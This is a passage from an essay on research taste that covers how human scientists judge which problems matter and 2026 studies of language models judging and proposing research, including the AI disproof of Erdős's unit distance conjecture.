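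## How human scientists judge what is worth pursuing

A harness can remind an agent of its goal, but research often starts before anyone knows which goal is worth having. A biologist deciding what to study for the next five years can't look up the right choice, and most of the questions she could ask would lead nowhere. She needs research taste, the ability to judge which problems, methods and results are worth pursuing. If scientists get this ability from having something at stake, that supports the competence claim. If they learn it from other scientists, their sense of relevance is partly borrowed too.

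### Passion and apprenticeship

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that scientists need both passion and training. In *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research*, an extract from his book *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi (1958) argues that only a tiny fraction of all knowable facts interest scientists, and that scientists rely on passion to pick them out. Without passion, he writes, inquiry would spread out into "a desert of trivialities". When Johannes Kepler discovered how the time a planet takes to orbit the sun depends on its distance, he announced it with "sacred fury". Polanyi interprets this as a claim that the facts mattered to science, and he thinks such a claim can be right or wrong.

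Polanyi's later essay *The Republic of Science* (1962) divides scientific value into accuracy, systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of the subject. Weighing every pebble on a beach to the nearest milligram would be accurate but would have little systematic importance or intrinsic interest. Polanyi thinks the subject matter of physics is less interesting than that of biology, but that physics makes up for this with greater accuracy and broader theories.

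Polanyi gives no formula for combining the three. On his account, scientists largely learn their taste from other scientists. He thinks nobody can fully put the methods of science into words, so a novice has to learn them by working with a master, as in an art. He also writes that scientists judge the importance of a problem mainly by their community's standards, although their own work may force the community to change those standards.

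The passion Polanyi describes also differs from a stake in staying alive. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* contrasts bodily appetites, which drive individuals to satisfy themselves, with intellectual passions, whose results many people can share. Polanyi therefore supports the competence claim only if caring about the truth counts as having something at stake. Barandiaran and Almendros could accept that it does, since they count a person's identity as something to preserve.

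But Kepler was just as enthusiastic about his earlier theory that the spacing of the planets follows from fitting the five regular solids inside one another. That theory was wrong, and he was still defending it decades later. His excitement kept him working on both ideas, but he couldn't have used it to tell which one was right.

### What laureates learned from laureates

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States for her book *Scientific Elite* (1977). Of 92 American laureates, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students or junior colleagues. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mentored 11 future laureates.

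The laureates in her interviews thought it very important to find good problems, and typically said they had learned to recognise them during their training. One recalled that his supervisor had steered him away from endless detail and small gains in accuracy. Another said he had learned that unimportant experiments are as hard as important ones, and often harder. This kind of training is close to what Polanyi means by apprenticeship.

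However, the numbers alone don't show that the older laureates passed on their taste. *Social stratification in science* (2024), a study of leading British scientists, explains that in Zuckerman's account eminent scientists look for outstanding students while ambitious students look for eminent scientists. The students may have had good taste before they arrived. More than half of Zuckerman's laureates had fathers who were scientists, science teachers, engineers or doctors, so some may have started learning it at home. Older laureates also nominate their former students for the prize and lobby for them.

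In LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024), the economist Richard Tol compared Nobel winners with other people who could have won. Among candidates who deserved the prize, those who had studied under a laureate were less likely to win it, though he presumes that such a teacher helps someone get considered. The student won before the teacher in a remarkable number of cases. The interviews are therefore better evidence of learned taste than the family trees, although people can be wrong about where their abilities come from.

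### The theorems mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, examined what mathematicians choose instead of what they remember. The main source is Mathlib, a large library of theorems with proofs that a computer has checked. Its contributors mark the main results in each file, curators put some theorems on lists such as "100 theorems", and the community gives some of them names. Gangloff treated these three practices as separate judges and looked for weights that would predict each one's choices:

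I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Here x is a theorem and each φ measures one of its features, such as the length of the statement, the size of the proof, or the length of the chain of earlier results the proof depends on. Each weight w is how much the judge cares about that feature. All the features can be measured as soon as someone has proved the theorem, before anyone else has used it.

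To test the weights, take one theorem that the judge singled out and one that it didn't, both from the same area of mathematics, and see which gets the higher score. Tossing a coin would put the right one first in half of such pairs. Gangloff compared each judge's own weights with a single set shared by all three, and calculated how much of the predictive signal the shared set keeps:

share = (A(shared) − 0.5) / (A(own) − 0.5)

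A is the proportion of pairs in the right order. Out of 1,000 pairs involving a contributor's main result, the contributors' own weights put 783 in the right order, 283 more than the 500 expected by chance. The shared weights put 758 in the right order, 258 more than chance. The shared weights therefore achieve 258 / 283, or 91 per cent, of the improvement over chance that the contributors' own weights achieve.

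| Who singles out the theorem | Right with own weights | Right with shared weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors marking main results | 78.3% | 75.8% | 91% |
| Curators compiling lists | 83.3% | 82.9% | 99% |
| The community giving names | 83.0% | 82.2% | 98% |

The three judges therefore have similar preferences. Their shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and draw on a deep chain of results from several areas. This is only a tendency, since Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is valued even though it takes only a few lines.

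Weights fitted to a single area of mathematics predicted mathematicians' choices in that area no better than weights fitted to all areas together. Individual mathematicians do have stable tastes of their own, but these are small compared with what mathematicians share. Gangloff looked at which results authors put in the introductions of their papers, and estimated how each author departed from the shared weights, once from each half of their work. The two estimates agreed four to six times more than estimates from random sets of papers in the author's main field.

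These shares describe only the part of mathematicians' taste that the features can capture. Even a judge's own weights mispredict about one pair in five or six. Some of those errors are noise, but others could reflect an insight that no feature measures, and a large share doesn't show how personal that insight is.

### A judge with nothing at stake

Gangloff also asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. The model had not been trained on the choices it was supposed to predict. Given both the statement and the proof, it predicted main results and named theorems about as well as the features did, and it did better than them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this advantage to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that teachers and textbooks treat as landmarks. Combining the model with the features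 worked better than using either alone.

In ordinary research papers, where a program can't easily trace what a proof depends on, the model did better than the features. It ranked a result from the introduction above another result in the same paper in 66.9 per cent of pairs. The model might have memorized some of these papers, so Gangloff also tested it on 1,418 papers posted after its release. It did slightly better on those than on older papers from the same fields.

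Each of these recent papers was a new case, and the model could partly predict what the authors would emphasise even though a wrong prediction had no consequences for it. This counts against a broad version of the competence claim, but not against a version limited to cases where mathematicians' existing taste offers no guidance. How well models propose research of their own is a separate question.

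### Why shared taste is not yet objective value

Mathematicians who share a taste have also had much the same education. If they all learned from the same textbooks to admire a certain kind of theorem, they would agree about it whether or not it deserved admiration. Before 2016, professional Go players also agreed on what a good opening looked like, but strong programs then led them to revise parts of that view. Go players can test their taste by seeing who wins, but mathematicians have no comparable test of which theorems matter.

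Gangloff's approach is to test whether the shared taste holds among people who share less of that background. The more widely it holds, the less likely it is to be one group's habit. Weights from Mathlib predicted which theorems from the "100 theorems" list appear in Metamath, a library built by a different community, almost as well as Metamath's own weights did (76.9 per cent of pairs against 77.8). But on theorems whose names don't come from a person, such as the commutative law, the Mathlib weights did worse than chance, ranking them above other theorems in Metamath in only 41.6 per cent of pairs.

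Gangloff accepts that no such comparison can establish objective value, because all the judges are people doing mathematics today. Scientists also value mathematics for what it lets them predict or calculate, and a theorem useful to an engineer may score poorly under these weights.

### How often experts disagree about the same paper

Judges who share general preferences can still disagree about particular cases. In Mathlib, two judges agreed on only 3 to 10 per cent of the theorems that either one singled out. This is partly because the judges have different purposes. A list of famous theorems, for example, would not include the main result of every file.

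NeurIPS is a leading conference on machine learning. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees independently review the same 166 submitted papers. The committees made different decisions on 43 of them, or 26 per cent.

That may sound like good agreement, but most papers at NeurIPS are rejected, and two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each accepts a proportion p of the papers at random, they will disagree on

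2p(1 − p)

of them. The committees accepted about 22.5 per cent, so random decisions would have produced disagreement on about 35 per cent of papers. The actual figure of 26 per cent is better than that, but it means that each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23 per cent.

Cortes and Lawrence later checked citations of the 2014 papers. They found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations among accepted papers, but some correlation among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are, however, an imperfect measure of importance.

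So when a language model and an expert disagree about whether a paper is important, that alone doesn't show the model misjudged it. We would first have to know how often another expert would disagree with the first.

### When scientists have more or less to lose

Reviewers have little to gain from the papers they judge, whereas authors may have spent years on them. This personal stake does not seem to make authors better at predicting how their work will fare. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues surveyed authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021. The median author gave their paper a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions. Co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers made the greater scientific contribution, and authors' rankings disagreed with the committees' decisions about as often.

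Predicting acceptance isn't the same as judging importance, and an author might rightly think the reviewers missed the point. But authors knew roughly how many papers NeurIPS accepts, and most of their papers can't have been in the best quarter. Having something at stake seems to have made them too optimistic.

Other research looks at what happens when failure is less of a threat to scientists' funding. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists who had won early-career prizes but depended on ordinary grants. The institute supports scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health are shorter, pay for a specific project, and are harder to renew after a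 failure.

The Howard Hughes programme increased the number of papers its scientists published by an estimated 39 per cent, and the number in the top 1 per cent by citations by an estimated 96 per cent. The scientists also published 35 per cent more flops, papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. Because their total output grew by about as much, flops were roughly the same share of their papers as of the comparison group's, but top papers were a larger share.

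Less fear of failure apparently didn't make these scientists choose worse problems. The study was not randomised, though, and the programme also offers generous funding and prestige, which may attract better students and more citations.

Tenure, which gives a professor a permanent job, also reduces what a scientist can lose. In a 2025 study, Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues tracked over 12,000 American academics and found that after tenure, the academics produced more novel work but fewer highly cited papers. Novel work may take longer to attract citations, and tenured professors have other duties, so the decline doesn't show that their judgment got worse. Together, the two studies suggest that job security encourages scientists to take risks but doesn't reliably help them pick the ones that succeed.

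A defender of the stakes argument can point out that neither study removes the scientist's interest in the question. A tenured biologist may care about her work as much as ever. A scientist whose own life depends on the answer has a stake closer to what Jonas had in mind.

In 2010, David Fajgenbaum, a medical student in Pennsylvania, developed a severe form of Castleman disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's organs. Researchers thought a signalling protein called interleukin-6 drove the disease, but he relapsed while taking a drug that blocks that protein. He then studied blood samples taken before his relapses and found signs that a different pathway, mTOR, was overactive. Sirolimus, which doctors had long given to kidney transplant patients, blocks that pathway. He began taking it in 2014 and has remained in remission for more than a decade.

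Fajgenbaum's illness explains why he worked on a rare disease that few others studied, why he kept going, and why he was willing to try the drug. It also gave him a strong reason to doubt the accepted explanation, because the treatment based on it had failed him. But the failed treatment and the blood samples would have been evidence for a healthy researcher too. He interpreted them using his knowledge of immunology, and other patients with as much at stake didn't find the answer. His story is also well known because it ended well, and patients who pursued the wrong idea seldom become famous.

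Having a stake in the outcome seems to influence which problems researchers take on and how long they persist, but there is much less evidence that it makes their judgment more accurate. It can also distort their judgment. Clinical trials often keep both patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the new drug, because people who badly want it to work are more likely to see an improvement.

### Someone who cares about being right

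The most convincing reply from the stakes side is that learned taste may still need a person who cares about being right. Someone who has only learned which theorems mathematicians admire has no reason to object when they admire the wrong ones, whereas a scientist who wants to be right does, even if objecting hurts her career. Polanyi thought scientific training should enable people to object in this way, because it teaches the accepted view while giving them grounds to oppose it.

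Fitting Gangloff's weights means making them match what mathematicians chose. If mathematicians overvalued long proofs, the fitted weights would be biased toward long proofs too, and this bias would not show up as an error in the fit.

According to this reply, caring about the truth is what matters, and a person can care about the truth without having anything to lose. The reply also doesn't explain how a scientist who cares would know that the shared taste is wrong. If she can find out from an experiment or by checking a proof, a machine can use the same evidence. If she can't, caring gives her a reason to keep looking, but she may look in the wrong place, as Kepler's devotion to his regular solids shows.

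Persistence may still matter most for ideas whose value nobody can see at first. Gangloff found that definitions are much harder to judge than theorems. Features available when a definition is written ranked Mathlib's main definitions above others in only 60.9 per cent of pairs, and the language model did so in 54.9 per cent. Ranking definitions by how much later work used them was more accurate, at 67.7 per cent, but a definition's form didn't show in advance how useful it would be. Someone has to work with a new concept long enough to find out what it makes possible, and a mathematician who cares about the idea may do so when everyone else has lost interest.

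A program could also persist with new definitions without caring about them. Gangloff suggests that it keep them provisionally and judge them by how useful they turn out to be. But neither a mathematician nor a program can try every possible definition, so both must first decide, without evidence of usefulness, which ones are worth trying.

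## How well language models judge what is worth researching

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models have research taste. Much of the disagreement comes from their different tasks, because recognising a good paper is easier than thinking of one. In one study, a model trained on citation counts picked the more cited of two papers about 83 per cent of the time. In the other, language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which had little in common with what researchers went on to publish.

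### Learning taste from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which of two papers has more citations. They started with 2.1 million papers posted online by the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same field and year where one had significantly more citations than the other, which gave them 720,341 pairs. The model reads the titles and abstracts of a pair, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. A correct pick is rewarded with 1 and a wrong one with 0, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to rewards more likely.

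One pair, both from July 2025, was an algorithm for training language models and a method for generating their training data. The judge reasoned that the algorithm would stay useful longer because data-generation methods change quickly, and the algorithm did have more citations.

The table shows the best judge's results. A pair counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper whichever is shown first, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

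| Test papers | Before this training | After training on all fields | After training on computer science only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 81.2% | 70.9% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 77.4% | 71.2% |
| All fields | 69.7% | 82.7% | 76.4% |
| All fields, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% | – |

The model had much of this taste before the extra training, when it already did far better than guessing. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6 per cent without any training on these pairs. Both models had presumably learned from ordinary text what scientists find important.

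The judge also improved in fields left out of its extra training, but less than when it was trained on them. Its physics score rose by 6.5 points after training on computer science alone, and by 16.8 points after training on all fields. For another model, Qwen2.5-32B, training on computer science worked as well as training on all fields, so the amount of transfer depends on the model. All of these fields had precedent, though, because language models are trained on text about subjects such as physics before they are trained to compare papers.

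The judge did as well on new papers from 2025 as on older ones, but the standard of importance was still familiar, because what researchers cite changes little in a year. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers attract few citations at first and become very influential later. Until then, such a paper counts as the worse one of its pair in the training data, so the judge learns to pass over work whose value few people can see yet.

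They then used a judge of this kind to train a model that proposes research. The model suggests several follow-up ideas to a paper, the judge compares each idea with every other one, and an idea earns

reward = comparisons won / (number of ideas − 1)

After training, the proposer's ideas beat the untrained model's in 81.5 per cent of comparisons. However, three other language models judged the comparisons, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. With a judge that had not been trained on citations, the proposer still won 73.0 per cent. So most of its advantage over the untrained model did not depend on citation data.

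### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' research proposals against people's later work. The researchers gave agents based on six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. Each agent searched this literature and wrote one proposal. The researchers then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

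To compare what two documents cite, they divide the number of references the documents share by the number of different references in both. If a proposal cites four papers, a 2026 paper cites six, and two of these are the same, the overlap is 2 / 8 = 0.25. Each document then gets its overlap with the most similar document on the other side, and the overall score is

match = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the average for the proposals and b is the average for the human papers. Suppose there are two human papers with no references in common, and every proposal copies the references of one of them. Then a is 1 but b is only 0.5, and the score is 0.67. Proposals therefore can't get full marks by all imitating the same paper.

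To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another language model then judges, for each heading, whether two documents agree. Agreement counts for more where it is rare:

weight = −log₂(share of 2026 papers that agree with a similar 2026 paper under this heading)

One of the 2026 papers is about language models made up of many "experts", only a few of which are active at any moment. Fetching an expert that isn't in fast memory takes time, so the paper retrains the part of the model that selects experts to choose recently used ones more often. Proposal A leaves the model unchanged and tries to predict which experts it will need next. Proposal B retrains the selector, as the human paper does. The table omits the type of contribution, which has almost no weight because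 nearly every paper shares its type with another paper.

| Heading | 2026 papers that agree with another | Weight | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 1.82 | agrees | agrees |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 1.23 | agrees | agrees |
| Approach | 4.0% | 4.65 | differs | agrees |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 3.79 | differs | agrees |
| **Share of the total weight** | | | **27%** | **100%** |

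If A were the only similar proposal, the human paper would count as 27 per cent matched. The final score is the average over all human papers.

Papers written by people rarely match each other either. Scored the same way against the other papers from 2026, they got 16 to 21 per cent on citations and 11 to 14 per cent on ideas, depending on the area. The language models' scores were about 26 per cent of the human scores on citations and 18 per cent of them on ideas.

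Writing more proposals didn't close the gap, even when there were as many proposals as human papers. More information about the field didn't help much either. Agents that received statistics on its most common problems and methods usually did worst on citations. But the comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because a researcher publishing in August 2026 could build on a paper from February, while the agents' literature stopped in December.

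Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models find the right directions but miss the concrete approaches. Their figures for individual headings, which cover two of the six models, only partly support this. Llama 4 Scout stayed at roughly a third of the human level under every heading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at its best in each area, reached 6 to 18 per cent of the human level on problems, 5 to 14 per cent on approaches and 0 to 3 per cent on research plans. The models' approaches rarely match those in human papers, but approaches rarely match between human papers either. Relative to the human level, the clearest weakness is in DeepSeek's plans for testing its ideas.

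### Would either test notice an original idea?

Both studies score models by how well they agree with people. A good proposal that no researcher thought of in 2026 would count as a miss in IdeaTaste, and a judge trained on citations has no examples of good work that everyone ignored. So neither score can show whether a model has good judgment where human precedent runs out.

Zhong and colleagues accept that a proposal can be good without closely matching human ideas, and their results suggest that a high match is weak evidence of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. The ratings cover only 16 proposals per model, but they cast doubt on matching as a measure of taste.

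The same expert review was meant to answer the objection that the models might be finding opportunities people had overlooked. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which was which, and each document got two reviews. Half of the proposals shared an idea, or at least a problem, with a 2026 paper. The other half had no human counterpart, and these should have done well if the objection were right.

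| Rating out of 100 | AI proposals | Human papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, with a counterpart | 39.2 | 50.0 | 10.8 |
| Overall, no counterpart | 37.9 | 49.0 | 11.0 |
| Feasibility, with a counterpart | 66.2 | 74.5 | 8.3 |
| Feasibility, no counterpart | 61.5 | 76.3 | 14.8 |
| Expected success, with a counterpart | 54.2 | 69.0 | 14.8 |
| Expected success, no counterpart | 46.6 | 72.4 | 25.8 |

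Reviewers thought the proposals that resembled no human paper were the least likely to work, and Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That is probably right for most of them. However, the overall rating hardly changed, and the gap in expected success between human papers and proposals widened partly because human papers scored slightly higher when no proposal resembled them. The reviewers also labelled 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-generated, so many of their ratings may reflect what they expect from AI.

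A harder problem is that the reviewers predicted success and nobody tested their predictions. Their sense of what will work comes from the same research community whose papers served as the standard. Before 2016, professional Go players would probably have marked down many of the openings they later adopted. And a proposal without a counterpart in 2026 may not be new, because researchers may have tried and abandoned the idea years ago.

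An average can also hide a few excellent ideas. One reviewer mistook a proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 for a human paper and gave it 75 out of 100. The proposal, which had no human counterpart, was to use a technique for finding topics in text to find recurring patterns in a program's internal model of its surroundings. Someone would have to try the idea to find out whether it is any good.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, tried to measure originality more directly. Ten language models rated 300 papers from six disciplines, and the researchers compared the ratings with scores calculated from publication databases. The correlation was close to zero for conceptual innovation, novelty of content and disruption of earlier work.

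This could mean that language models recognise popular work but not original work. However, no experts rated the papers. The score for conceptual innovation, for example, comes from the concepts and topics that a database assigns to a paper, so a model could judge originality well and still fail to reproduce that score.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, looked at a smaller decision. They described machine learning projects to eight language models and asked them to choose each project's next step from two options, one from the project's own authors and the other from a similar paper. In one case, a team had trained programs to answer biomedical questions by searching the literature. The team wanted to give these programs tools for following citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the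 programs' decisions.

The models chose the authors' option in both orders in 45.0 to 67.5 per cent of the 80 pairs, and the alternative in both orders in 15.0 to 36.2 per cent. At least four of the eight models consistently preferred the alternative in the same 24 pairs, so some departures from the authors' choice reflect shared preferences, not random errors. The models often favoured making a result larger or more general.

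Such a preference might be a bias or an improvement, and the experiment can't show which. The authors' suggestions are a weak standard, since nobody knows whether they were the best next step. In a small pilot, people chose them in 61.1 per cent of answers, but each person saw only one order, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the models' figures.

### Giving an agent a real research question

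Good research judgment may become apparent after the proposal stage, when the first experiments fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that had not yet been published. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a system was built for.

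The research teams behind the papers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and $3,000 for its own running costs, plus computing for experiments. The same teams graded the results and judged whether the answers mattered. They gave one of the model's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments on their own. Their first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after tests with small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked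 for gave no advantage. One author called this conclusion a "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

The agents also asked language models to review their drafts. The models found many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among a large number of minor complaints. The agents treated the complaints as roughly equal and mostly responded by adding qualifications, so, as in the car wash example, having the decisive information did not change what they did.

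This also helps explain why language models can do well at judging research but poorly at proposing it. A model may recognise that a study is weak without knowing how to design a better one. However, Kirgis and colleagues can't establish how good the AI reviews were, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

The agents' poor use of their budgets may reflect a missing capability rather than a lack of stakes. One agent stopped with 59 per cent of its budget left, although its own reviewer still recommended rejection. That could support the stakes argument, since a doctoral student whose career depended on the paper would hardly have stopped there. But when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake and used up the $3,000 budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents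 have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour. In trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 had written even worse papers, so more reasoning improved the papers although the stakes were the same.

The agents could also draw on human precedent, because they had the conference's review form and could read any number of accepted papers. The questions were new, but the standard for a good answer was well documented, so this failure doesn't support the claim that a model's borrowed sense of relevance fails only where precedent runs out.

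Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers who ran the study disclose that they were known sceptics about rapid AI self-improvement. But Cortes and Lawrence found that NeurIPS reviewers are better at spotting poor papers than good ones, so two firm rejections are stronger evidence than two acceptances would have been. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs, found no sign that the agents had faked results, and published the material for one of the papers so that others can check it.

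### A problem that mathematicians had already chosen

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a square with one-unit sides give four such pairs. Flattening the square into a diamond whose shorter diagonal is also one unit long gives five.

For large numbers of points, Erdős found an arrangement based on a grid that gives at least

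n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least

n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero that doesn't shrink.

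The model did not choose the problem; researchers at OpenAI gave it the conjecture, according to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*. Mathematicians had long considered the question important. Erdős had offered a prize for an answer, and a 2005 book that OpenAI quotes calls the conjecture "possibly the best known" problem in its field.

Nine outside mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the result. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), they published a simplified proof that they had verified, along with their comments. They describe the model's original proof as completely valid but say that people improved it significantly. OpenAI had asked for this companion paper, but anyone can check a mathematical proof for errors.

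Their views of its importance are more mixed. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had submitted it. Gowers also writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Daniel Litt, another of the nine, called it "the unique, interesting result produced autonomously by A.I. so far".

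Several experts thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Such a proof would usually need new insights that mathematicians could apply elsewhere. When Larry Guth and Nets Katz solved a related Erdős problem, mathematicians later used their methods to solve many others. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

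Within the problem, however, the model had to make an unusual judgment about what was relevant. It arranged points on a plane using class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for other purposes. It also looked for a counterexample to a conjecture that most specialists believed. Those specialists could have gained reputation by settling the question, but none of them found this answer in eighty years. Jacob Tsimerman, who also contributed to the companion paper, told Scientific American that AI systems can keep working in difficult territory for longer than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed.

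Kirgis and colleagues observed nearly the reverse. They tested a different model, so the comparison is rough, but the tasks may explain part of the difference. A model can find a gap in a proof and try to repair it, whereas an agent that gets a negative result from a small experiment may not notice that the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many agents work on a mathematical problem in rounds, passing partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. After OpenAI announced its solution to the unit distance problem, the researchers ran their system on the same problem, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds it produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's solution. This makes it less likely that the choice of tools was a fluke of one model, although the researchers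 already knew that the conjecture was false.

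## Whether new combinations of familiar parts are enough

OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture by applying class field towers to points on a plane. Mathematicians had known about both for decades, and only the combination was new. If most new things combine familiar parts in this way, a language model may not need precedent for the combination itself.

According to the recombination thesis, an unprecedented situation consists of parts that people have already met. A system that has inherited judgments about those parts and rules for combining them could then work out what matters in the whole. Nobody has watched a child's skeleton grow on Mars, but doctors have studied children's growth and astronauts' bone loss in weightlessness. A model that combined these findings would at least identify the hips as something to check.

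### Safe apart, dangerous together

In the 1980s many people took terfenadine for hay fever, and doctors routinely prescribed the antibiotic erythromycin for infections. Each drug seemed safe, but patients who took them together could develop a disturbed heart rhythm that was sometimes fatal. Erythromycin slows the enzyme that normally breaks down nearly all the terfenadine before it reaches the heart.

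The harm from two drugs is

harm(A, B) = harm(A) + harm(B) + interaction(A, B)

Even if the first two terms are zero, the last can be large, and researchers can't find it by testing each drug alone. Nobody can test every combination of every medicine either, since just twenty drugs form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

A system that combines two verdicts of "safe" will therefore get this case wrong. It can do better by combining descriptions of how the drugs act. Anyone who knows that terfenadine disturbs the heart at high concentrations, that an enzyme removes it and that erythromycin slows the enzyme can predict the danger before any patient takes both. They can then judge the predicted result by a familiar standard, that a heart should keep beating.

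So the thesis is plausible only if the system first combines the descriptions and then judges the result. To do that, it needs to know how the parts interact and have a standard that still applies. Having something to lose provides neither the knowledge nor the standard, just as it didn't alert the sleeper to the carbon monoxide.

### How much of invention is recombination

Examiners at the US Patent Office label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, one of which covers the use of superconductors above a certain temperature for measuring and testing. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) used these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*. They treated each code as a building block and each distinct set of codes as a combination.

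They found that 77 per cent of patents had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but by the end of the period this had fallen to about 12 per cent. After about 1870 new codes became much rarer, while new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate:

new combinations ≈ 0.6 × new patents

About 60 of every 100 new patents combined technologies in a way no earlier patent had, and the rest reused an existing combination.

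These figures may understate how often inventors create new parts. When the patent office introduces a code, examiners apply it to older patents that fit, so a code from 1990 can count as a nineteenth-century technology. Examiners also don't need a new code when existing ones can describe an invention, even if the invention is original.

Even if nearly all inventions are combinations, inventors still have to choose which parts to combine. The patent codes allow about 13 billion pairs, and most of those would be useless. Youn and colleagues give the examples of exploding prosthetics and espresso-making toothbrushes. Inventors return to some combinations far more often than a random search would, and in about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes fall within one broad class of technology. The patent records don't show how the inventors knew where to look.

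Scientific papers show a similar mix of habit and novelty. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and compared how often that pair occurred across the literature with how often it would occur by chance:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Suppose two journals are cited together 1,200 times, while random citing would produce about 1,000 with a standard deviation of 20. Then z, the number of standard deviations above chance, is 10, and the pair is conventional. A negative z means that scientists combine the two journals less often than chance would. The median z of a paper's pairs measures how conventional the paper is overall, and the tenth percentile measures how conventional its more unusual pairs are.

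Most science is very conventional. According to *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, a later book chapter on this work, fewer than 4 per cent of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had a median below zero, and 41 per cent had a tenth percentile below zero. The most successful papers combined a highly conventional base with a few unusual pairs. Uzzi and colleagues found that such papers were twice as likely to be highly cited, meaning in the top 5 per cent.

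As in the drug example, the value of an unusual pair seems to depend on what surrounds it. But the result doesn't show that adding an odd reference would improve a paper. Journals are only a rough stand-in for ideas, and a conventional base may attract citations simply because more readers can follow the paper.

### What language models can combine

In 2023 Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues designed a test called Skill-Mix to find out whether language models can combine skills in ways their training text is unlikely to contain. The model has to use several randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor or self-serving bias, in a few sentences on a given topic. A list of 100 skills yields about 75 million sets of five, and each set can go with many topics, so most of these combinations have probably never appeared in print. GPT-4 combined five skills often enough for the researchers to conclude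 that it was doing more than repeating its training data.

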